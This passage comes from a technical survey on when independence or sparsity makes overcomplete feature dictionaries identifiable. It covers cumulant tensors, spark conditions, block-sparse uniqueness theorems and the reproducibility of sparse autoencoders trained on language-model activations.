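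None of these conditions is known to be the true boundary. Rontogiannis and colleagues observe in simulations that De Lathauwer's condition is not necessary, and they cite later algebraic methods that work without it. The more important gap here is that Yang's theorem concerns general complex tensors of the $(L,L,1)$ type, whereas a cumulant tensor is real and symmetric and has terms of the general type. Because symmetric tensors are a special case, all of them could lie in the theorem's exceptional set, so the theorem does not automatically apply to them.

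### What a circle contributes

The weekday feature makes a good test because we can calculate its cumulant by hand. Let $z$ be uniform on a circle of radius $r$ in the plane of $V$, and write $w=V^{\top}u$. Then $w\cdot z=r|w|\cos\theta$ with $\theta$ uniform. The mean of $\cos^2\theta$ is ½ and the mean of $\cos^4\theta$ is ⅜, so

$$\kappa_4(w\cdot z)=\Big(\tfrac38-\tfrac34\Big)r^4|w|^4=-\tfrac38\,r^4\,|V^{\top}u|^4 .$$

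Seven evenly spaced, equally frequent points give the same value, since $\cos2\theta$ and $\cos4\theta$ also average to zero over them. If the feature is active on a share $p$ of inputs and zero otherwise, the coefficient becomes $\tfrac38\,p(1-2p)\,r^4$. This is positive for rare features and zero at $p=\tfrac12$, where the feature cannot be detected from fourth-order statistics.

Now try to write the same term with single directions. Let $e_1,e_2,e_3$ be unit vectors along three lines in the plane, 60° apart, and let $\varphi$ be the angle between $w$ and $e_1$. From $\cos^4\varphi=\tfrac38+\tfrac12\cos2\varphi+\tfrac18\cos4\varphi$, the two cosine terms cancel when we add up the three lines, which leaves $3\cdot\tfrac38=\tfrac98$. Hence

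$$|w|^4=\tfrac89\sum_{k=1}^{3}(e_k\cdot w)^4 .$$

The starting angle dropped out, so the identity holds for every rotation of the three lines. A circle therefore has the same fourth cumulant as three independent one-dimensional sources, and each rotation gives a different triple of sources. Such sources exist for any $p$ up to ¾, and if each has variance $pr^2/3$ and fourth cumulant $p(1-2p)r^4/3$, together they match the circle's covariance as well as its fourth cumulant. A method that decomposes the tensor into single directions has no basis for choosing one triple over another.

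But all these triples span the same plane, and $|V^{\top}u|^4$ is zero exactly when $u$ is perpendicular to that plane. The term therefore determines the plane but no direction inside it. This is the best argument for decomposing into blocks.

The ambiguity is only in the fourth cumulant, because the full distribution rules out independent sources along lines. If such sources produced the circle, varying one while fixing the others would move $z$ along a straight line. A line meets the circle in at most two points, or three if we add the origin for inputs where the feature is absent. Each source would therefore have at most three values, and finitely many such sources can reach only finitely many of the circle's infinitely many points.

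### Three planes: a count and a warning

For the three planes in four dimensions, the parameter count looks encouraging. A plane in four dimensions has four free parameters and a general symmetric core on it has five, so three blocks have $3\times(4+5)=27$ parameters, while the symmetric fourth-order tensor has 35 distinct entries. If each plane holds a circle, the core's only parameter is its strength, and the total falls to 15.

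Such a count can only suggest that a decomposition is unique, and in this very example it misleads. The three planes belong to a family

$$V_\alpha=\begin{pmatrix}\cos\alpha\, I\\ \sin\alpha\, I\end{pmatrix},\qquad \alpha=0^\circ,\,60^\circ,\,120^\circ .$$

For a fixed $u$, the squared length $|V_\alpha^{\top}u|^2$ has the form $m+n\cos(2\alpha-\beta)$, where $m$, $n$ and $\beta$ depend only on $u$. If we square this and sum over the three planes, the terms in $2\alpha$ and $4\alpha$ cancel, leaving $3m^2+\tfrac32n^2$. Increasing all three angles by the same amount gives three different planes but the same sum. So when the circles have equal radius and frequency, we cannot distinguish these triples of planes from the covariance or the fourth cumulant.

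Unequal radii do not solve the problem. The fourth cumulant then fixes five sums, one for the constant term and two each for the frequencies $2\alpha$ and $4\alpha$, but there are six unknowns, three angles and three strengths. A less symmetric distribution within each plane might solve it. For the circles, sixth-order statistics resolve the ambiguity, because the frequency $6\alpha$ does not cancel in the sum over planes 60° apart.

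Xiao, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Identifiable but Hard to Estimate*, find the same limitation for single directions. They mix $q$ identical symmetric sources along $q$ equally spaced lines in a plane, so that only the common rotation is unknown. Cumulants of order below $2q$ carry no information about the rotation. With three lines, it therefore can't be estimated from fourth-order cumulants, which most algorithms for overcomplete mixtures use.

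### Is there a theorem for overcomplete subspaces?

No published theorem appears to establish when independence identifies an overcomplete set of subspaces. Kofidis (2026), in *Beyond Tensor Probabilistic Independent Component Analysis*, describes links between independent subspace analysis and block term decompositions, including the block-diagonal cumulant tensor. The paper presents these links as preliminary ideas and leaves open how to define and compute a combined model.

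The shifting argument for single directions gives part of an answer. To remove the term of a subspace $V_k$, we shift $u$ perpendicular to all of $V_k$. The coordinates $V_1^{\top}u$ can then move in every direction, provided that $V_1$ and $V_k$ meet only at the origin. So if the true subspaces meet one another only at the origin and no block is Gaussian, each true subspace must share at least a line with some subspace in any rival dictionary. This excludes the rotated triples of planes above, since their planes meet the true planes only at the origin.

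Rivals that do share lines can exist, and the same three planes provide an example. Let $q_1,q_2,q_3$ be unit vectors 60° apart in two dimensions, and take nine independent non-Gaussian sources $s_{gj}$, with $s_{gj}$ along the direction $V_gq_j$. Grouping them by $g$ gives the three planes $V_g$ with components $z_g=\sum_js_{gj}q_j$. Grouping them by $j$ gives three other planes, where plane $j$ consists of the vectors whose upper and lower halves are both multiples of $q_j$. Both groupings describe the same $x$ with independent groups. Every group is also irreducible in the sense of the complete-case theorem, since it mixes three non-Gaussian sources along three lines of a plane.

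In superposition, an irreducible component can still be a sum of more independent parts than it has dimensions, so irreducibility is no longer enough to identify the subspaces. A theorem would also have to exclude such sums. The argument about lines and points shows that the circle is not one. The nine sources do form such a sum, and their finest description is nine single directions, which Eriksson and Koivunen's result identifies.

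### Do activations meet the assumptions?

Everything so far assumes that the features are independent, but there is good reason to doubt this in language, where days and months, for instance, appear together in dates. To gauge how much such dependence matters, suppose two one-dimensional features are each active on a share $p$ of inputs, with value $+1$ or $-1$ at random, and a share $\rho$ of the inputs that activate one also activate the other. Each feature's own fourth cumulant is $p-3p^2$. The cross-cumulant, which is zero under independence, is $\rho p-p^2$.

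With $p=1\%$ and $\rho=10\%$, the cross-cumulant is about 9% of each feature's own cumulant. If the two features always occur together, it is slightly larger than their own. Mutual exclusion does far less damage, with a cross-cumulant of about −1%. The cross terms involve both subspaces, so a decomposition has to either merge the two blocks or distort them. In simulations with an invertible mixing matrix, Ribot and colleagues found that enforcing full independence can harm the estimate when the sources are not fully independent, and that their weaker assumption gives more stable recovery. No one seems to have extended that approach to overcomplete subspaces.

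Size is a more immediate obstacle. A symmetric fourth-order tensor has about 14.6 billion distinct entries at $d=768$ and about 12 trillion at $d=4{,}096$. Any estimate from a sample is also noisy, which makes the tensor harder to decompose. Sidiropoulos, De Lathauwer and colleagues (2016), in *Tensor Decomposition for Signal Processing and Machine Learning*, note that finding a tensor's rank is NP-hard and that a best approximation of a given low rank may not exist.

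Podosinnikova and colleagues avoid the fourth-order tensor by using generalised covariances, which are covariance matrices of the data after reweighting each sample by $e^{t\cdot x}$. For independent single directions, every such matrix is a weighted sum of the matrices $a_ja_j^{\top}$. The algorithm collects more of these matrices than there are sources and searches their span for matrices of rank one. They conjecture from experiments that it succeeds with up to about $d^2/4$ sources, or 147,456 at $d=768$. Their proof covers random directions and fewer than about $2d\log d$ sources, or roughly 10,000 at the same $d$.

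The same search would have the circle's ambiguity in another form. For a two-dimensional block, the generalised covariances can span every symmetric matrix on the plane, including $vv^{\top}$ for each vector $v$ in it. The algorithm would then return an arbitrary direction in the plane, and repeated runs would return others. To handle blocks, it would have to search for the whole set of matrices that share a plane.

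Even with unlimited computing power, recovering the subspaces can require a prohibitive number of samples. Xiao and colleagues study an estimator that is given the number of sources, their distribution and the spacing of the lines, and has to find only a single angle. For ten lines in a plane, it needs about 60 million samples to keep the error below 4.5° with a success rate of at least 75% at every rotation. The number of samples needed grows exponentially with the number of lines, even though the data remain visibly non-Gaussian.

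This is close to a worst case because equal spacing cancels the low-order information. If the known spacing is uneven enough, the covariance alone can determine the angle. Feature directions scattered over thousands of dimensions are unlikely to have that symmetry, but we have no comparable bound on how many activations would suffice for them.

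## Can sparsity identify an overcomplete dictionary without independence?

Sparsity can identify a dictionary without independence, at least when each atom is a single direction. If each activation uses only a few atoms, and the combinations vary enough across activations, only one dictionary can reconstruct them all with so few atoms. But the theorems that prove this assume near-exact reconstruction, and the most general ones require more samples than anyone could collect, so they may not apply to sparse autoencoders.

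In this section, $A$ is a $d\times m$ matrix whose columns $a_1,\dots,a_m$ are the atoms. Each activation is $x=Ac$, where the code $c$ has at most $k$ non-zero entries.

### Atoms as intersections

In signal processing, this problem is known as sparse component analysis. Georgiev, Theis and Cichocki (2005), in *Sparse component analysis and blind source separation of underdetermined mixtures*, gave conditions on the dictionary and on the sparsity of the codes under which the data determine both the dictionary and the codes. An activation that uses only atoms 1 and 2 lies in the plane they span, so sparse data lie on a union of subspaces, one for each combination of atoms that occurs. An atom lies in every subspace whose combination includes it, so we can find the atoms by intersecting the subspaces.

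If four atoms in three dimensions have no three in one plane, and two are active at a time, the data lie on six planes, one for each pair of atoms. Each atom lies on three of these planes. Atom 1, for example, lies on {1,2}, {1,3} and {1,4}. Planes with no atom in common, such as {1,2} and {3,4}, also cross, but only two planes meet along such a line. The atoms therefore lie along the four lines where three planes meet. Another dictionary of four atoms would also have to cover the data with six planes. Given enough samples on each true plane, those six planes must be the true ones, so its atoms must lie along the same four lines.

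In *Robust overcomplete matrix recovery for sparse sources using a generalized Hough transform*, Theis, Georgiev and Cichocki (2004) built an algorithm for this kind of data. Its running time grows only linearly with the number of samples. Their later version, in *Robust sparse component analysis based on a generalized Hough transform* (2007), searches the whole space for hyperplanes on which the data cluster.

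In the example, an activation on the line where {1,2} and {3,4} cross has two equally sparse codes, even though the dictionary is unique. If the coefficients vary continuously, such activations have probability zero.

### Spark

Ruling out ambiguous codes altogether takes a stronger condition on the dictionary. Every $k$-sparse code is unique exactly when $\operatorname{spark}(A)>2k$, where the spark is the smallest number of atoms that are linearly dependent. If two different codes with at most $k$ active atoms give the same activation, $A$ maps their difference to zero. That difference has at most $2k$ non-zero entries, so this cannot happen when $\operatorname{spark}(A)>2k$. If the spark is $2k$ or less, we can split a dependent set of atoms into two groups of at most $k$ atoms that produce the same activation.

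The pentagon of five features in two dimensions has spark 3, so a $k$-sparse code is guaranteed to be unique only when $k=1$. This is why features 1 and 3 together could produce the same activation as feature 2.

Any $d+1$ vectors in $d$ dimensions are dependent, so the condition limits $k$ to $d/2$. Garfinkle and Hillar (2016), in *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation of noisy signals*, show that almost every matrix reaches this limit. At $d=768$, that allows 384 active atoms, far more than the 64 or so in a typical SAE. But three atoms in one plane are enough to reduce the spark to 3, regardless of the rest of the dictionary. Deciding whether a given matrix satisfies the condition is also NP-hard.

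### Why enough supports force the dictionary

The spark condition also suffices when the dictionary is unknown, if the samples are varied enough. *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* (Hillar and Sommer, 2011) proves this with a counting argument. Suppose each of the $\binom mk$ possible supports occurs in $k\binom mk$ samples, with coefficients in general position, so that any $k$ samples from one support are linearly independent. Let $B$ be another dictionary with $m$ atoms that also reconstructs every sample from at most $k$ of them.

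The rival dictionary $B$ also has only $\binom mk$ supports, so at least $k$ of the samples from any true support must share a support in $B$. Those $k$ samples span the $k$-dimensional subspace of the true support. The $k$ atoms of $B$ in the shared support span at most $k$ dimensions, so the two subspaces coincide. A combinatorial lemma then uses the matching subspaces to match individual atoms, which shows that $B$ equals $A$ up to the order and scale of its columns. The proof does not require $B$ to satisfy the spark condition, whereas an earlier proof by Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein did.

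This takes $k\binom mk^2$ samples. If the coefficients are random, $k+1$ samples per support suffice with probability one, for a total of $(k+1)\binom mk$. That is about 452 million samples for 100 atoms with five active, and about $10^{182}$ for 16,384 atoms with 64 active.

Garfinkle and Hillar drop the requirement that every support occur. They need only a collection of supports in which each atom appears equally often, say $r$ times, and in which the supports containing atom $i$ have no other atom in common. They call the second requirement the singleton intersection property. For example, if 100 atoms are arranged in a $10\times10$ grid, the 20 supports formed by the rows and columns are enough, because each atom is the only one that its row and column share.

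For general $m$ and $k$, arranging the atoms in a circle and taking each run of $k$ neighbours gives $m$ suitable supports. This reduces the total to $m(k-1)\binom mk+m$ samples. With 100 atoms and five active, the number of samples needed for non-random coefficients falls from about $3\times10^{16}$ to $3\times10^{10}$. The binomial coefficient remains because the counting argument needs $(k-1)\binom mk+1$ samples for each support.

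Their theorem also covers noise. If the rival matches every noiseless sample to within $\varepsilon$, and $\varepsilon$ is below a threshold, then every atom is correct to within $C\varepsilon$ after reordering and rescaling, where $C$ depends on the dictionary and the codes. The spark condition has to hold only for unions of two supports in the collection, so a dictionary can be identifiable even if some codes that never occur would be ambiguous.

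The rival may also have too many atoms, which matters because nobody knows how many features a language model has. With $m'>m$ atoms, the rival must contain at least $m-(r-1)(m'-m)$ of the true ones, provided that $m'(r-1)<mr$. In the grid, where $r=2$, a dictionary of 120 atoms contains at least 80 of the 100 true atoms. The guarantee weakens quickly as the supports overlap more. With $r=5$, the same 20 surplus atoms lower the guaranteed number of true atoms to 20.

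### Fewer samples under other conditions

For complete dictionaries ($m=d$), *Identifiability of Complete Dictionary Learning* (Cohen and Gillis, 2018) avoids the combinatorial numbers by using hyperplanes instead of $k$-dimensional subspaces. Any $m-1$ atoms span a hyperplane. There are only $m$ of these hyperplanes, and an activation with $k$ active atoms lies on at least $m-k$ of them.

Suppose an alternative dictionary lacks one of the true hyperplanes. Each of its $m$ hyperplanes can contain at most $m-2$ well-spread points from the missing hyperplane, and each point must lie on at least $m-k$ of them. The missing hyperplane can therefore contain at most $m(m-2)/(m-k)$ such points, and one more rules out the alternative. The resulting bound on the total number of points is of order $m^3/(m-k)^2$, or about 111 for 100 atoms with five active. The argument does not extend to overcomplete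 dictionaries, because the atoms that remain after removing one usually still span the whole space.

The distribution of the samples matters as well as their number. Cohen and Gillis construct nine points in three dimensions, three on each of three planes, that fit two different dictionaries. Their example refutes a commonly used condition from Georgiev and colleagues. The nine points lie where two sets of three planes cross, which would not happen by chance. Nine points split four, three and two across the three planes can determine the dictionary.

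Sun and Huang (2025), in *Global Identifiability of Overcomplete Dictionary Learning via L1 and Volume Minimization*, get rid of the binomial coefficient for overcomplete dictionaries by changing what the learner minimises. Let $X$ hold the activations as columns, $C$ the codes, and $C_{i\cdot}$ all coefficients of atom $i$. Subject to $X=AC$, they minimise

$$\tfrac12\log\det AA^{\top}+\max_{\|w\|^2=d}\;\sum_{i=1}^m w_i\,\|C_{i\cdot}\|_1 .$$

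The second term favours small and sparse coefficients. Lengthening the atoms would reduce it but increase the first term, which measures the volume of the dictionary. The minimiser is the true dictionary if the codes are strongly scattered. Roughly, this means weighted combinations of the rescaled codes, with weights between −1 and 1, must cover a prescribed region of the cube $[-1,1]^m$. The region is a ball when $m=d$ and larger when the dictionary is overcomplete.

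If the supports are uniformly random and the coefficients Gaussian, the condition holds with high probability for a number of samples of order $(m^2/d)\log(m^2/d)$. For 16,384 atoms in 768 dimensions, that expression is about 4.5 million, but it omits the sparsity $k$. In the probability bound, the number of samples also grows with $(m/k)^2$, which raises it to about 150 billion for $k=64$, still far below $10^{182}$. The remaining obstacle is computation, since the problem is NP-hard and no known algorithm is guaranteed to find the global minimum.

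| Result | Dictionary | What replaces independence | Sufficient samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hillar and Sommer | spark above $2k$ | every support occurs, with varied coefficients | $(k+1)\binom mk$, random coefficients |
| Garfinkle and Hillar | spark condition on the supports used | supports that single out each atom | $m(k-1)\binom mk+m$ |
| Cohen and Gillis | complete | well-spread points on every hyperplane that omits one atom | order $m^3/(m-k)^2$ |
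| Sun and Huang | overcomplete | strongly scattered codes | order $(m^2/d)\log(m^2/d)$ for fixed $k/m$ |

### Does training find the unique dictionary?

These theorems compare dictionaries that already reconstruct the data with few atoms, but they do not guarantee that training an SAE produces such a dictionary. The clearest results concern the TopK SAE, which keeps a preset number $k$ of the largest coefficients and sets the rest to zero.

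Tang, Saini and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, analyse the training loss when features are independent and so rare that two almost never occur together. The loss then splits into one term per feature, which measures how well the SAE reconstructs that feature's direction on its own. While the set of latents each feature activates stays fixed, the loss is convex in either the encoder or the decoder when the other is held fixed.

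They show that an SAE with more latents than features can reach zero loss without recovering any of the features. This does not contradict Hillar and Sommer. If only one feature is active and the SAE may use only one latent, that latent's atom must point along the feature. The zero-loss failures occur only when the SAE activates several latents per feature, which is more than the data require.

Training can also get stuck. Tang and colleagues' example has two orthogonal features and two latents. Latent 1 responds to both features and outputs their average, $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$, while latent 2 is dead and receives no gradient. This is a partial minimum, meaning that no change to the encoder alone or the decoder alone reduces the loss within this activation pattern. Partial minima like this exist for every achievable assignment of features to latents in which some latent responds to more than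 one feature. This helps explain why resetting dead latents works, as it did in their test on Llama 3.1 8B.

Their remedy is feature anchoring, a penalty that ties some latents to directions already known to be features. On synthetic data with 1,000 features in 768 dimensions, it raised the share of features that a TopK SAE recovered from 84.9% to 87.6%. On embeddings from the image model CLIP, 30 anchors raised the share from 0% to 24%, but the true features were unknown, so the average embeddings of image classes were used in their place. Because anchoring supplies some feature directions in advance, it does not show that sparsity alone identifies the rest.

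Wang, Quach and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency*, train an ordered SAE to reconstruct each activation from only the first $\ell$ latents, for varying $\ell$, which pushes common features to the front. If the spark exceeds $2k$, the codes are non-negative and the features differ in frequency, the global minimum is the true dictionary, ordered by frequency. The proof assumes the classical uniqueness result, so it also requires sufficiently varied codes.

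Their toy experiment shows how far training can fall short of that minimum. They drew 100 random atoms in 80 dimensions, with five active per sample, so the spark condition almost certainly holds. After training on 100,000 samples, an ordinary TopK SAE's atoms had an average cosine similarity of 0.48 with the true atoms they were matched to, while the ordered SAE's reached 0.81. Two ordinary SAEs trained from different random seeds were more similar to each other (0.57) than to the true atoms. On Gemma-2 2B, the ordered SAE was more consistent than the ordinary one for its earliest latents but less consistent over the whole dictionary.

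### When is an SAE itself identifiable?

We have no true dictionary to compare with on real activations, but we can check whether two training runs agree. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) defines identifiability as agreement in both the dictionary and the codes, up to the order and sign of the atoms. The paper proves that matching dictionaries do not guarantee matching codes, since for some dictionaries two equally accurate encoders can choose different supports.

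The positive theorem has three conditions besides low reconstruction error. First, the dictionary must nearly preserve the lengths of codes, but only on unions of two observed supports. Second, for each observed support, the coefficients must vary over a region of positive volume. Third, for every atom $i$, two randomly chosen supports must have a positive probability of sharing only $i$, and no two atoms may always occur together. This third condition is close to the singleton intersection property. If two SAEs satisfy these conditions, their disagreement goes to zero as their reconstruction error does.

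To get closer to these conditions, Nelson and colleagues allow negative coefficients, penalise overlap between atoms that are active together, and replace the one-step encoder with one that refines the code over five steps. They tested these changes on synthetic data with 4,096 random atoms in 768 dimensions. The average similarity between matched atoms from two runs was 0.61 for a TopK SAE and 0.999 with all three changes.

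On activations from Pythia-160M, a small language model, the same combination gave the lowest reconstruction error but the least stable dictionary, with a similarity of 0.80 against 0.81 for TopK. Allowing negative coefficients, with no other change, gave the most stable dictionary, at 0.87. Nelson and colleagues blame the optimisation. Another possible explanation is that these activations are not sparse sums of 4,096 fixed directions, in which case the error cannot approach zero and the theorem guarantees little.

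### Different seeds, different dictionaries

Larger comparisons between seeds confirm that flat SAEs are only partly reproducible. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, count a latent as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both match those of the same latent in another SAE with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Two SAEs with 32,768 latents, trained on Pythia-160M with the same data in the same order, shared 42% of their latents. For SAEs with 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. Even with nine seeds, about 35% of an SAE's latents appeared in no other run. Many of these unmatched latents had good explanations, so a latent can look interpretable without being reproducible.

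Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2 that differed only in their initial weights. They matched latents across runs by decoder direction alone, which is a looser test. About 52% of the latents reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, while 10% reappeared in at most 5%. Removing the unstable latents did little harm to the reconstruction or to the model's predictions. More training reduced the unstable share at first, but it levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

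The unstable share rose from 5% to 12% as $k$ increased from 32 to 80, and Paulo and Belrose also found less overlap at larger $k$. We would expect this if spare latents leave room for alternative solutions. SAEs with an $\ell_1$ penalty had almost no unstable latents, but they explained less of the variance at similar sparsity (83% against 89%).

Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that unstable latents are different bases for the same subspace. In a synthetic test, they placed 20 of 100 features in a single plane of a 32-dimensional space. The other 80 features reappeared in nearly every run, but the 20 in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. The theory predicts that features in a plane will be hard to recover, because any three directions in a plane are linearly dependent, which lowers the dictionary's spark to 3.

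The evidence from GPT-2 is weaker. The unstable latents of one run span much the same subspace as those of another, but that subspace has an effective dimension of about 450 to 500 out of 768. A shared subspace that large is consistent with many small ambiguous subspaces, but it doesn't show that they exist.

### Why correlated features are still a problem

None of the theorems assumes independence, but independence would provide the variety of supports they require, because every combination of features would have some chance of occurring. Dependent features can also provide enough variety. Garfinkle and Hillar's condition, for example, allows mutually exclusive features, because it does not require any support to contain both.

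Features that occur together are the difficult case. Suppose feature 1 never occurs without feature 2. Every support that contains atom 1 then contains atom 2 as well, and for any number $t$,

$$c_1a_1+c_2a_2=c_1(a_1+t\,a_2)+(c_2-t\,c_1)\,a_2 .$$

We can therefore replace $a_1$ by $a_1+t\,a_2$ without using more atoms. Requiring non-negative coefficients only limits the range of $t$. The data determine the plane spanned by the two atoms, and also $a_2$ if feature 2 sometimes occurs alone, but they do not determine $a_1$.

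If the two coefficients also keep a fixed ratio, sparsity favours the wrong dictionary. When both always equal 1, the single atom $a_1+a_2$ reconstructs the pair, so the wrong code has one active atom where the true code has two. Feature absorption can arise this way. For example, a latent for "Border Collie" also includes the "dog" direction, and the general "dog" latent does not activate on that breed. The theorems exclude this case by requiring the coefficients to vary freely.

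In practice, most correlated features sometimes occur apart, which is enough to identify the dictionary given unlimited data. But suppose feature 1 is active on 0.4% of tokens and occurs without feature 2 on one in a thousand of those. Then only one token in 250,000 distinguishes $a_1$ from $a_1+t\,a_2$. The wrong dictionary needs one extra latent on that token, which adds nothing to a TopK SAE's loss if it has a latent to spare. Otherwise, for moderate $t$, the added error is about a thousandth of the feature's own variance. By comparison, the GPT-2 SAEs with $k=64$ leave about 11% of all variance unexplained.

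A feature that varies continuously around a circle is an extreme case. If two atoms span its plane, both coordinates are non-zero on almost every input where the feature is active, whichever basis we choose for the plane. We therefore cannot identify either atom from the supports, however many samples we collect.

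## Does uniqueness extend to groups that are not known in advance?

Uniqueness extends to unknown groups if every group has the same known size and the groups are active in enough different combinations. The data then determine each group's subspace without anyone specifying which atoms belong together. The atoms inside a group remain undetermined, as they did for the circle in its plane. Kong and Lucey (2015) proved this for a problem in computer vision in *On the Uniqueness of Group Sparse Coding*. Kong and Lucey (2016) treat reconstructing changing 3D shapes from 2D images as learning a dictionary with block structure.

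### The block theorem

Let $V=[V_1,\dots,V_G]$ be the true dictionary, with $b$ atoms in every block. A code is $s$-block-sparse if at most $s$ of its blocks are non-zero. The dictionary satisfies block RIP for $2s$ blocks with constant $\delta$ if

$$(1-\delta)\|c\|^2\le\|Vc\|^2\le(1+\delta)\|c\|^2$$

for every $2s$-block-sparse code $c$. The theorem requires $\delta<1$ and $s<G$.

Now let $V'$ be a rival dictionary that also has $G$ blocks of size $b$. Suppose that for every $s$-block-sparse code $c$ there is an $s$-block-sparse code $c'$ with $Vc=V'c'$. Then there are a reordering $\pi$ of the blocks and invertible $b\times b$ matrices $L_g$ such that

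$$V_g=V'_{\pi(g)}L_g\qquad\text{for every }g.$$

These are the same ambiguities that independent subspace analysis leaves in the complete case.

If $\delta<1$, no non-zero code with up to $2s$ active blocks maps to zero. *Block-Sparse Recovery via Convex Optimization* (Elhamifar and Vidal, 2011) shows that, for a known dictionary, $s$-block-sparse codes are unique exactly when this property holds. The property replaces the spark condition for single atoms and is weaker because it concerns only whole blocks. For example, any two of the three planes in four dimensions satisfy block RIP with $\delta=\tfrac12$, so the theorem applies when one plane is active at a time. As a flat dictionary of six atoms, the same matrix has spark 3, which is too low to guarantee unique codes with two active atoms.

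### How the proof works

When only one block is active, every vector in the subspace of $V_1$ must lie in the subspace of some rival block. There are finitely many rival blocks, and finitely many smaller subspaces cannot cover a subspace, just as finitely many lines cannot cover a plane. The subspace of one rival block must therefore contain that of $V_1$, and because the rival subspace has dimension at most $b$, the two are equal. Two true blocks cannot match the same rival block, since their subspaces would then coincide and violate block RIP.

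Kong and Lucey's version of this step has a gap. They assume that if two activations have one-block codes in the rival dictionary, the sum of those codes is the one-block code of the activations' sum. This need not hold, because codes in the rival dictionary may not be unique. The covering argument does not require this assumption.

For $s>1$, suppose we have matched every set of $s$ true blocks with a set of $s$ rival blocks that has the same span. Block RIP implies, for example, that the spans of blocks $\{1,2\}$ and $\{1,3\}$ intersect only in the subspace of block 1. Intersecting matched spans therefore turns matches between sets of $s$ blocks into matches between sets of $s-1$ blocks, and repeating this step eventually matches single blocks.

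It remains to show that the spans match. Suppose each of the $sb$ coefficients of a fixed combination of $s$ true blocks ranges over a finite set of values. Some combination of rival blocks reproduces the activation of each resulting code, and there are at most $\binom Gs$ such combinations. If the set of values is large enough, then by a result from Ramsey theory there are two values for each coefficient such that a single rival combination reproduces the activations of all $2^{sb}$ codes built from them. If two of these codes differ in only one coefficient, their activations differ by a nonzero multiple of one atom, so that atom lies in the span of the rival combination. This holds for every atom in the true combination, so the rival span contains the true span, and comparing dimensions shows that they are equal.

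### How much data does it take?

The theorem assumes that every $s$-block-sparse code occurs, which would take infinitely many activations. The counting argument from the single-atom theorems gives a finite number. If any $sb$ codes from the same combination of groups are linearly independent, then $(sb-1)\binom Gs+1$ activations per combination suffice, because at least $sb$ of them must use the same combination of groups in any rival dictionary. For 50 planes with two active, this gives about 4.5 million activations in total, compared with about $5\times10^{13}$ for 100 single atoms with four active. The total is smaller for planes because there are 1,225 possible supports instead of 3.9 million.

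Not every combination has to occur either. The smaller collections of supports that Garfinkle and Hillar allow for single atoms also appear to be enough for blocks of equal size. For example, with 100 planes in a $10\times10$ grid, the 20 combinations formed by the rows and columns would suffice.

Kong and Lucey also assume an exact fit. Garfinkle and Hillar's noise bound should extend to blocks, because most of their proof compares subspaces, but the extended bound may tolerate very little noise. The bound depends on the least favourable set of samples. With 1,000 planes and one active at a time, the counting argument requires 1,001 different directions in each plane, and at least two of those are within 0.18° of each other. The bound allows less error as this angle gets smaller.

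### When blocks always occur together

If two planes are active on exactly the same inputs, the data determine at most the four-dimensional space that the planes span together. Any two planes that span this space fit equally well, and so does a single four-dimensional block.

The ambiguity is smaller if block 2 sometimes occurs alone but block 1 never occurs without it. As with single atoms, we can then tilt block 1 towards block 2 without activating any more blocks, by replacing $V_1$ with $V_1+V_2T$ for any $b\times b$ matrix $T$. For planes, $T$ has four free numbers, compared with one for single atoms.

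A block is a group of atoms that always occur together. The single-atom theorems of Garfinkle and Hillar and of Nelson and colleagues exclude such atoms, but the block theorem covers them because it does not require recovering each atom individually.

### When a block is really two

If the two directions in a supposed block are never active together, the data lie on two separate lines instead of filling a plane. The theorem assumes that every code occurs, so it does not apply here, and the grouping is arbitrary. For example, if only one of ten lines is active at a time, the lines can be paired into five planes in 945 ways, and every pairing reconstructs each activation from one active block.

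Between these extremes, the best grouping depends on what we count. Let two features of dimension $b$ be active together on a share $p$ of inputs, and let exactly one of them be active on a share $q$. If each active block costs $\gamma$ plus its dimension, two separate blocks cost $(\gamma+b)(2p+q)$ on average, while a merged block costs $(\gamma+2b)(p+q)$. Merging is cheaper when

$$\gamma p>bq.$$

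For two planes with $\gamma=1$, this means merging them if they occur together more than twice as often as apart. A different $\gamma$ can change the best grouping for the same data. Without a penalty on dimension, merging is never worse, and a single block containing everything is optimal. *Dictionary Optimization for Block-Sparse Representations* (Rosenblum, Zelnik-Manor and Eldar, 2010) therefore sets a maximum block size. Its algorithm repeatedly merges the two blocks that are active together on the most samples, as long as the merged block stays within that maximum. In noiseless simulations with 20 three-dimensional blocks in a 30-dimensional space and two blocks active, it recovered 93% of the blocks. The paper gives no uniqueness theorem.

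In the complete case, irreducibility needs neither a maximum size nor a cost $\gamma$, but it merges features that occur together even slightly more often than chance. It would probably merge days and months into one component. The block theorem separates them as long as each also occurs without the other in enough combinations.

### When blocks are too wide

Suppose an analyst uses three-dimensional blocks for the three planes in four dimensions. A three-dimensional subspace that contains plane 1 meets each of the other planes in at least a line, because $3+2-4=1$. Some activations of feature 2 then also lie in the block for feature 1. With four-dimensional blocks, one block covers the whole space and the other two are unnecessary.

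In higher dimensions, a block that is one dimension too wide need not intersect neighbouring blocks, but nothing determines its extra direction. If the learner minimises the number of active blocks, the most useful extra direction is one from a feature that often occurs with the block's own feature.

Allowing too many active blocks has a similar effect. If each data point lies in one plane but the learner may use two, almost any three planes will fit the data, because two planes in general position span four-dimensional space.

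A penalty on block width can help. Dalili and Mahdavi train block dictionaries with a nuclear-norm penalty, which adds up the singular values of each block's reconstruction map and so pushes unneeded dimensions towards zero. They study a single feature distributed uniformly over a sphere of radius $t$ in its $b$-dimensional subspace, with one active block per input. If the blocks have at least $b$ dimensions and the penalty's weight is positive and below $t^2/b$, every global minimum assigns almost all inputs to one block whose map spans exactly the feature's subspace. Dividing the inputs between two blocks increases the loss, because each block would have to cover all $b$ directions and would add its own penalty for them.

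This result allows the block to be wider than the feature, but only in a setting with no neighbouring features that the block could absorb. Dalili and Mahdavi leave the extension to superposed features open. One of their six-dimensional blocks for GPT-2 responds to days, months, years and seasons, each in a different region of the block. We cannot tell from the theory whether the block has merged four features or captured one feature about time.

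### Is a circle rich enough?

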